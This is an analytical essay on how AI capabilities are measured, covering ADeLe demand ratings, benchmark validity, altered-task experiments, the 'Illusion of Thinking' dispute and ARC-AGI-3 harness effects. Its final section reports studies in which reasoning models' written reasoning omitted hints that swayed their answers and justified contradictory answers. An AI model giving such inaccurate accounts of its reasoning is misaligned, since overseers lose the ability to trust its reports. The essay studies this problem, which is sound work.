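To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items at each level and discard any with a higher rating on another scale. For example, an item rated 3 for critical thinking processes stays if all its other ratings are 3 or lower. They then calculate the share of remaining items that the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to these shares, which falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. An ability of 4 means that the model fails about half the items at level 4.

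For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on 3,785 items, of which it answered 62 per cent correctly. If someone copied each of the 699 level 5 items 500 times, its overall success rate would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The ability score depends only on the model's own answers, unlike a score based on item response theory or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

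The score can still change if the mix of items changes. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of two questions, one at level 5 for reasoning and at most 2 on every other scale, and the other at level 5 on every scale. The second is presumably much harder, but both count equally towards the reasoning score. Another example is a hypothetical model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences. If an item demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, the model will probably fail because it lacks natural science knowledge, but the failure lowers only its formal science score.

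### Comparing a system with an item

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The last row below shows the result of the item response formula for each ability separately, with the demand as the difficulty and a discrimination of 1.

| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Ability D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
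| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting the demand | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The system falls two levels short on ability B, so evaluators predict that it will fail the item and can explain why. They can also ask what would change the forecast, such as a better system or an easier version of the item.

The prediction depends on how the four chances are combined. If the system must meet every demand and the chances are independent, its chance of success is 0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 7 per cent. But the simple formula in the *Nature* supplement averages the chances, along with a term for guessing. Without that term, the ordinary average is 67 per cent and the geometric mean is 52 per cent, and neither predicts failure. With 18 scales instead of four, a single weakness would lower the average even less.

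Zhou and colleagues therefore make their main forecasts with a random forest, which learns from a model's past results how to combine the ratings. It builds many decision trees, each a series of questions such as "Is the demand for logical reasoning above 3?", and averages their predictions. This gives better forecasts, but it is harder to see why the forest predicts a particular failure.

### How far the raters agree

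Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings. They took 50 items for each scale, or 900 in all, and three of them rated each item independently. They then discussed any item on which two ratings differed by at least two levels, and settled the others by majority vote. They measured agreement with this index:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

The human raters' average agreement was 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings was 0.86. For critical thinking processes, the figures were 0.88 and 0.91. Researchers usually regard agreement above 0.7 as good.

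This index can be high even when ratings often differ by one level. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. Two ratings that differ by one level have a variance of 0.5, which gives an agreement of 1 − 0.5 / 2.92 = 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore have differed from the human raters by one level on four items out of five and still reached 0.86. Yet an error of one level can change a forecast from 50 to 73 per cent in the item response formula.

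GPT-4o also made some larger errors. It gave a question about fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences. The human raters gave it a 0, probably because the question concerns natural science. Zhou and colleagues report no case in which GPT-4o rated an item two or more levels too low.

Other checks are more reassuring. When the researchers shuffled the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's new and old ratings was 0.92. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did, and its ratings led to equally good forecasts on unseen tasks. The ratings are therefore not specific to one model, though language models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Raters who had not helped write the rubrics would provide a stronger test.

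### Whether critical thinking can be separated

An item that requires a lot of critical thinking also tends to require a lot of abstraction. Zhou and colleagues found only two pairs of scales with a correlation above 0.8, and both pairs included "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction". That scale correlated strongly with the metacognition scales and with logical reasoning.

They argue that two scales are redundant only if nobody could write an item high on one and low on the other. By that standard, critical thinking is probably separable. Checking a hundred expense claims against a list of rules, while tracking which claims need a second look, requires monitoring but little abstraction. Completing a pattern of unfamiliar shapes can require a new concept but little monitoring.

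Measuring the two abilities separately takes more than a few such items. Suppose that ratings on two scales are roughly normal, with the same average and a standard deviation of one level, and correlate at 0.8. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 0.63 levels. Only about one item in 640 would have ratings two or more levels apart, which is about 25 items in the whole collection. An item with the same rating on both scales can also count towards both ability scores, which makes the scores more alike.

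The forecasts provide little evidence that critical thinking needs a separate scale. The researchers shuffled the ratings on one scale at a time and measured how much worse the random forest became. Calibrating knowns and unknowns mattered most of the 19 inputs, while critical thinking processes ranked fifth from the bottom. Accuracy on unseen benchmarks hardly fell when the forest used only the six most useful inputs, which exclude critical thinking processes. Critical thinking may still be important, because a correlated scale can supply the same information when its ratings are shuffled. Evaluators therefore cannot use these items to isolate what critical thinking contributes. They would need many items that require critical thinking but little abstraction, and many that require the reverse.

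The scale names can also mislead. The benchmarks score whether an answer is right, not whether the model could identify its answer as right. A high score for calibrating knowns and unknowns therefore means success on items that GPT-4o rated as requiring this ability, and a model could get that score just by having the knowledge to answer them.

### What 14 benchmarks measure

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its makers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they appear to measure:

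| Benchmark | Overlap |
|---|---|
| SciBench | 40% |
| Omni-Math | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17% |
| Math | 17% |
| Nine others, including the LSAT and SAT | 0% |

The team does not give a formula, but the percentages are consistent with dividing the number of abilities both claimed and measured by the number claimed, measured or both. SciBench's list has five abilities, so an overlap of two gives 40 per cent. The LSAT and SAT lists both include the ability "metacognition and critical thinking". Neither test has any overlap between claimed and measured abilities, so for each one this ability is either claimed but not measured or measured but not claimed.

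A benchmark with an overlap of zero may still require the abilities in question. In the preprint's analysis, a benchmark measures an ability well only if its items require that ability at a wide range of levels. A test whose items all require logical reasoning at level 3 does poorly by this standard, even though nobody could pass it without reasoning logically. The standard makes sense for estimating how much of an ability a model has, but it is too strict for deciding whether a test requires the ability at all. The overlap percentage also depends on how finely the researchers divide abilities and how wide a range of levels they require.

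The ratings are more useful for explaining why scores on "reasoning" benchmarks conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 scored close to 100 per cent on GSM8K, 61.8 per cent on the easy half of a set of mathematics competition problems called OlymMATH, and 13.3 per cent on the hard half. The same ability can produce all three scores, because GSM8K's items demand little reasoning and the hard half of OlymMATH has many more items at level 4 than the easy half. Without the ratings, one could use the scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't.

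Harder items do not always require more reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, the more difficult "Diamond" subset of GPQA, a set of expert science questions, requires more knowledge but slightly less reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, adding discs mainly increases the volume of work, so they conclude that failure on large versions does not show an inability to reason. Critics could reply that carrying out a procedure accurately for a thousand moves is part of reasoning, or at least of problem solving. The ratings can't resolve this disagreement, because the rubrics already treat volume and reasoning as separate.

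### Predicting success on unseen tasks

To test their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 models. Each forest used the ratings and the model's results on some items to predict whether the model would answer other items correctly. They then made the test harder by withholding whole tasks from training, and later whole benchmarks.

They report two measures. One is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item the model got right received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Suppose the forecasts were 0.9 and 0.6 for two items the model got right, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two it got wrong. There are four pairs of one right and one wrong item, and the right item has the higher forecast in three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

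Calibration is whether the forecast probabilities are right on average. If the model succeeds on 76 of 100 items that were each given an 80 per cent chance of success, the calibration error for that group is 0.04. A forecaster also needs to distinguish the items the model will pass from those it will fail. Someone who gives every item the model's average score can be perfectly calibrated, but has an AUROC of 0.5 because the forecast is the same for every item.

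The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets, averaged across the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones. One comparison method used numerical summaries of the words in each question. Another fine-tuned a Llama model to predict success from the question's text. The last column comes from the *Nature* supplement, for which the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5.

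| Items to predict | 18 demand scales plus guessing | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from known tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.729 (0.001) |
| Items from unseen tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.704 (0.043) |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.699 (0.090) |

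On known tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama at sorting items, but they were better calibrated. Training with the ratings took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The ratings' advantage grew as the items became less familiar. On unseen benchmarks, the forecasts from word summaries were slightly worse than guessing, presumably because they relied on associations that held only in the training benchmarks.

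On unseen benchmarks, a single difficulty rating from one short question to GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.70, and the full set of scales raised this only to 0.75. Much of the scales' contribution there comes from measuring general difficulty. Rating abilities separately adds some information, but the results do not show that each scale corresponds to a real ability in the model.

The preprint and the *Nature* version report almost identical averages: 0.839 and 0.838 for known tasks, 0.810 and 0.811 for unseen tasks, and 0.747 in both for unseen benchmarks. Two captions in the *Nature* supplement swap the figures for unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks. This is probably a mistake, because the supplement's other tests consistently give lower figures for unseen benchmarks.

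A more important discrepancy is that the ADeLe Team probably presents AUROC as accuracy in a headline claim on Microsoft's website. The team reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks, but the AUROCs for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on new items from known tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85 on unseen tasks and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks.

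These differences matter if people use forecasts to decide which answers to check. Suppose a system is wrong 30 per cent of the time, forecast scores follow normal distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, and users accept without checking the 38 per cent of answers forecast as most likely to be right. About 12 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with about 4 per cent with an AUROC of 0.88. Forecasts for unseen benchmarks can therefore help people choose which answers to check, but they are not reliable enough to replace human review in medicine.

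Even the unseen benchmarks were collections of written questions with known answers, much like those used for training. The results are good evidence that demand ratings can predict success on other benchmarks of this kind. No one has yet tested whether the ratings can predict how an assistant will handle a long project with changing instructions.

### Choice of scales and newer models

Researchers chose the 18 scales from earlier theories and their discussions, so another group could have produced a different list. The ADeLe Team argues that the choice matters little if evaluators check which scales predict results. The supplement gives some support for the team's choice. The 18 scales predicted results better than Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that runs from remembering facts to evaluating ideas, even when the researchers added a general difficulty rating to Bloom's levels. But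 prediction can only show that a scale is useful for the tasks in the test. If no task requires planning, leaving out a planning scale would not make the predictions worse.

The collection contains only text and hardly any interactive tasks, and Zhou and colleagues say that the scales do not yet cover images, robots or navigation. The study's conclusion, which Cambridge Judge Business School quotes, is therefore too strong in calling the methodology "comprehensive".

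The 15 models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3, are also old, and none is among the strongest today. Their profiles still help show how different kinds of training affect a model's abilities. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason in steps did better at logic, abstraction and working out what other people think, and even some small ones were better at identifying relevant information.

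*Tracking AI progress* extends the analysis to 21 models and compares them with 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. It uses an imaginary student at the top 20 per cent, who solves every question that at least 20 per cent of students solved and fails the rest. Models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that could be compared. Real students are less consistent, so the imaginary one is probably stronger than a real student at that rank, which makes the result more convincing.

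The analysis also finds that the best models have passed level 5 on every group of scales. That claim is weaker, because no item is rated above 5, so higher scores are extrapolations. Zhou and colleagues fit each curve on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. In a simplified case, a model solves 80 per cent of the items at level 5. Its curve crosses 50 per cent at about 8.5 if it falls to 1 per cent at level 20, but at about 6.2 if it falls to 1 per cent at level 10. The same answers therefore give very different ability estimates, depending on what is assumed about levels where nobody has tested the model. Measuring current systems will require much harder items and rubrics that distinguish between those items.

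Peter Romero and colleagues have tried to tie the scales to the abilities of the world's population, which would replace the rule of thumb with data. *Tracking AI progress* uses some of their data but considers the extrapolation to all of humanity too fragile for now.

### Scales for what a model tends to do

ADeLe's ability scores do not separate the skill of critical thinking from the disposition to use it, since a model that notices a false premise but answers anyway gets the item wrong, just as if it had not noticed. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to write rubrics for propensities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, written by one of Zhou's co-authors, calls this extension particularly exciting and suggests using it to test whether AI systems behave as intended and remain under human control.

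A propensity needs a different kind of curve. More ability should not make success less likely, but a model can be too ready to object as well as not ready enough. One way to represent this is to give each item a lower and an upper limit, and to multiply two S-shaped curves:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ − lower))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−2(upper − θ)))

Here θ is the model's readiness to object. An item about a slightly doubtful claim might have limits of 3 and 7. A model at 5 responds well about 96 per cent of the time. Models at 2 and 8 both do so only 12 per cent of the time, the first because it accepts too much and the second because it objects too much. The score on this item can't distinguish these faults, so the evaluator also needs items where any objection is wrong and items where only a very sceptical model would object.

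The evaluator would also have to account for ability, because a model that never objects may be unable to find the flaw. A score for readiness to object means little unless readers know what instructions the model received, since instructions made a large difference to how o4-mini handled flawed premises.

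## Experiments with altered and unfamiliar tasks

ADeLe rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared on the internet or in a textbook, but outsiders can rarely check what a particular model was trained on. Experimenters can avoid this problem by altering the item. Changing the names and numbers should make a model start to fail if it memorized the answer, but not if it worked the answer out. Experimenters can also invent tasks unlike those in existing tests, which are closer to what a general assistant has to do when a user asks for something new.

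### What a drop in the score shows

If scores fall after a change that should not matter, such as a new name in a story problem, the original items were easier for the model, but not necessarily because it had memorized them. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and a reworded question may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. A system may also score lower than it could because it does not use its full ability on the test.

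The drop may also be due to chance. Suppose a model attempts the original and altered versions of 200 problems. It solves 30 problems only in the original version and 12 only in the altered version, and gets the same result on both versions of the rest. Its score is 9 percentage points lower on the altered versions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 15. With 50 problems and the same proportions, the interval would include zero.

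Experimenters can separate the effect of memory from that of added difficulty by making the same kind of change to newly written problems. If scores fall by 12 points on well-known problems but by only 3 on new ones, familiarity with the originals probably accounts for about 9 points of the larger drop. A score that does not fall is also inconclusive, because the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar variants, which would prepare it for new numbers but not necessarily for a new kind of problem.

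### Altered mathematics problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The drop in average accuracy ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for a small Mistral model. Changing names lowered accuracy less than changing numbers did. The smaller drops are weak evidence of memorisation, because new numbers can make a calculation harder and each original score came from only 100 questions.

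A second experiment kept the arithmetic the same and added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. An invented example is:

*A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. Five of the rolls are slightly flat. How many rolls are there?*

The correct answer is 96, because the five flat rolls still count, but a model that subtracts them gets 91. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 17.5 points lower on questions with irrelevant numbers like this, and one small model scored about 65 points lower. The arithmetic is no harder, so it can't explain the drops. The models may have learned to use every number in a school problem, which helps in exams but causes mistakes elsewhere.

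Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 of the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics problems. They wrote one version of each that could still be solved by the original method and another, changed just enough that the method no longer worked. On the second kind, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, and it often applied the old method anyway. Because those problems were also harder, the size of the drop doesn't measure memorisation, and the model's use of the old method is better evidence of it.

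All of these models are now old, and current ones make fewer such mistakes.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on altered versions of questions that most people find easy. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another requires it to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

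The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of five got it wrong in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but needed the same skill. An original question also had to be solved by at least three of the four people who tried it without tools. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 58 per cent of the prompts include an image.

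Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model with six correct answers scores 1. With five correct answers it scores 5/15, or one third, so a single slip costs a lot. Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

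| Model | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in four tries | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

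The five best models answer 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on one try, but average only 86 per cent when they have to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of capability, because they get at least one answer right in nearly every family of four prompts. This criterion is lenient, since a model meets it with one correct answer in 16, even if it gets one of the prompts wrong every time.

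The table suggests a different explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose remaining failures look more like specific things it can't do than random mistakes. Extra tries hardly help it, so it must be failing the same 2 per cent of prompts nearly every time. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 per cent, of families. Weaker models are less consistent, and across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model fails on some tries but not others.

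The variants also differ in difficulty for models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The human checkers had found nothing unusual about it, so people can be wrong when they judge by eye that a new task is "the same kind" as one a model has passed.

In only about 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. Misperceived images account for 73 per cent. These shares partly reflect the choice of items. The researchers selected prompts that made models fail, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests.

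The exam also doesn't establish that people are more consistent than the best models. No one tested people on whole families or repeatedly. A single person answered the original questions correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a person would get all four of a set of independent prompts right only 68 per cent of the time.

People, like language models, make systematic mistakes on simple questions. In an experiment in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models completed short everyday stories, such as one in which the soup gets "colder". Getting an item wrong the first time raised a person's odds of getting it wrong again nearly fourfold, and different models tended to fail the same items. Failing an easy question is therefore not enough to show that a system cannot reason, unless the same conclusion is drawn about people.

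### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Experimenters can also alter a problem by making it larger while keeping its rules the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of swapping rows of checkers, a river crossing, and rearranging stacks of blocks. They compared reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models.

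On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make the 31 moves needed for five discs but failed a river crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

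Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Some of the river crossings had no solution because they involved six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. The scoring program still counted a model's failure to solve them as an error, whereas a good faulty-premise test gives the model credit for noticing the flaw. Lawsen also objects that the large Tower of Hanoi puzzles ran into limits on output length, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

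The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those items, but the one about output length is weaker. If each move takes about ten tokens (pieces of words), the solution takes about 10,000 tokens for ten discs and 82,000 for 13, and the models were allowed 64,000. The limit can therefore explain failure at 13 discs, but it can explain the earlier failures at eight to ten discs only if the models wrote the moves out many times while thinking.

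An accumulation of small slips is a better explanation for at least part of the collapse. Suppose a model chooses each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time:

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model's accuracy on each move is the same in every row, yet its score falls from nearly perfect to almost zero. A plot of those scores against the number of discs would appear to show a sudden loss of ability.

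Lawsen's reply also mentions a preliminary test in which models wrote a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 discs. This avoids the output limit, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. The test shows that a model can state the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the model could have discovered it.

Later experiments supported part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) gave models only solvable river crossings, and the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve it a few moves at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) then split the 20-disc puzzle into single moves. They gave a small model a strategy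 in the prompt, called it separately several times for each move, and chose the move by vote. This method completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

The original results were therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long procedures when working alone. They gave little evidence of a general limit on reasoning and did not predict what a system built from similar models could do.

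### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The Tower of Hanoi is more than a century old, so a model has almost certainly been trained on text about it. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at any known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts.

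Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For tasks learned to a given standard, and leaving out several weights, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the system's experience already contains. Priors are what the system knows from the start, and experience is what it has learned from practice. Suppose two systems become equally good at a card game with a generalisation difficulty of 6, and both start with priors of 2. The first needs 1 unit of experience and the second needs 10. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first system a score of 6/3 = 2 and the second a score of 6/12 = 0.5.

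This definition suits the problem of unforeseen tasks better than a list of skills does, because it is about what a system does when it lacks a skill. But it is hard to apply, because nobody knows how to calculate the priors and experience of a model trained on much of the internet.

Chollet therefore designed puzzles on which prior knowledge should be of little help. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several shapes, and the second contains only the shape with a hole in it. The test-taker must work out this rule and draw the second grid for a new first grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

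*PotARCin* (2026) raises the further question of whether a model that draws the right grid for one of these puzzles has learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related tasks. A single correct grid is not enough to show that it has.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tells the history of the tests in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the winning program in a public competition solved about 20 per cent of the first version's hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In the 2024 competition, models that trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test reached 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. Faisal reports that the winning competition score rose from 24 per cent in 2025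 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not explained the colour code. The foundation infers that the training data contained many ARC puzzles, and suspects that leading models have been trained on huge numbers of generated ones. In Chollet's formula, such training counts as experience, so a given score implies less intelligence.

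ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games played on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. Players have a few possible actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell, but aren't told the rules or the goal. Later levels build on earlier ones. The hidden games differ in kind from the public ones, to make practising on the public games less useful.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

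level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25 per cent on that level. Later levels count for more, with each level weighted by its number. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent. One that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent. A low score can mean either that the system did not understand the game or that it understood slowly. The foundation also lets a system earn slightly more than full marks on a level, up to a cap, so a system can get a perfect total without matching the baseline on every level.

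The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would complete them all. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, though many games were finished by more than two.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, trace the best scores on hidden games up to July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds the September results, and Faisal gives those for November:

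| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Leading models went from solving almost nothing in the benchmark's games to solving all of them in eight months.

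### Which score measures the ability

A harness is the software around a model. It controls which tools the model can use, what information is kept between requests and how long conversations are managed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its models.

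ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. The gap between the setups is 45 points at "high" effort and 36 at "max". Effort hardly changes the score with the adapted setup but changes it a great deal with the standard one, perhaps because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct it at every move. The adapted runs also usually cost less. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

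ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every provider the same minimal interface, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win with it. This is a sensible way to compare models under equal conditions, but the ranking then depends on how well each model takes notes. Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8 per cent with that setup and 97.5 per cent with an adapted one.

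The 100 per cent figure is the better measure of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapted setup contains no hints about the games and lets the model keep its train of thought, as the human players could. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under one suitable set of conditions. The 70.3 per cent figure is still useful to developers whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests, because their users will get the weaker performance.

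The 100 per cent is the score of the model and its memory features combined. Customers can buy the same combination, so this is not much of a problem unless the harness contains the solution. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes harnesses that researchers built around a few public games and then tried on others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, it scored 0 per cent either way. The model could evidently play the first game once someone had found a suitable strategy, but that strategy did not transfer to the second.

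Other harnesses are more general and still make a large difference. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without this harness and 95 per cent with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the harness's benefit, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones.

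*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a freely available model, compressed to run on limited hardware without internet access. The system scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Its agents test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. There may therefore be no definite answer to how much of the 75.56 per cent is due to the model's own ability, because the model's contribution depends on the rest of the system.

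Evaluators can avoid some confusion by stating what they held fixed. A claim such as "GPT-6.2 Astra, with its reasoning preserved between moves and no other tools, learns new games of this kind" is clear and well supported. "GPT-6.2 Astra can solve unfamiliar problems" goes further than the evidence, because every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no other people. ARC Prize itself points out that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that the whole series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

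Chollet's definition also raises the question of how much a model learned before the test. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed on average 52 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which suggests very efficient learning. But the score counts only actions during the test. If a developer has trained a model on many similar games, the score leaves out the learning that took place during that training.

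### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Researchers can also read a model's reasoning for signs of whether it remembered an answer or worked it out. ARC Prize read Astra's notes and found a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves, which it took as evidence that the model builds a symbolic picture of each game. The notes were useful for later moves because the standard harness carried nothing else forward. In most tests, however, the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

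In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model then switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

The absence of any mention of a shortcut in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose a model uses a shortcut on half of all questions, mentions it in a quarter of those cases, and never mentions a shortcut it didn't use. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it used one is (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or 43 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before reading the reasoning.

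Models can also produce arguments for whatever answer they lean towards. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible justification each time. The best models of the time rarely did this. The rate was 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

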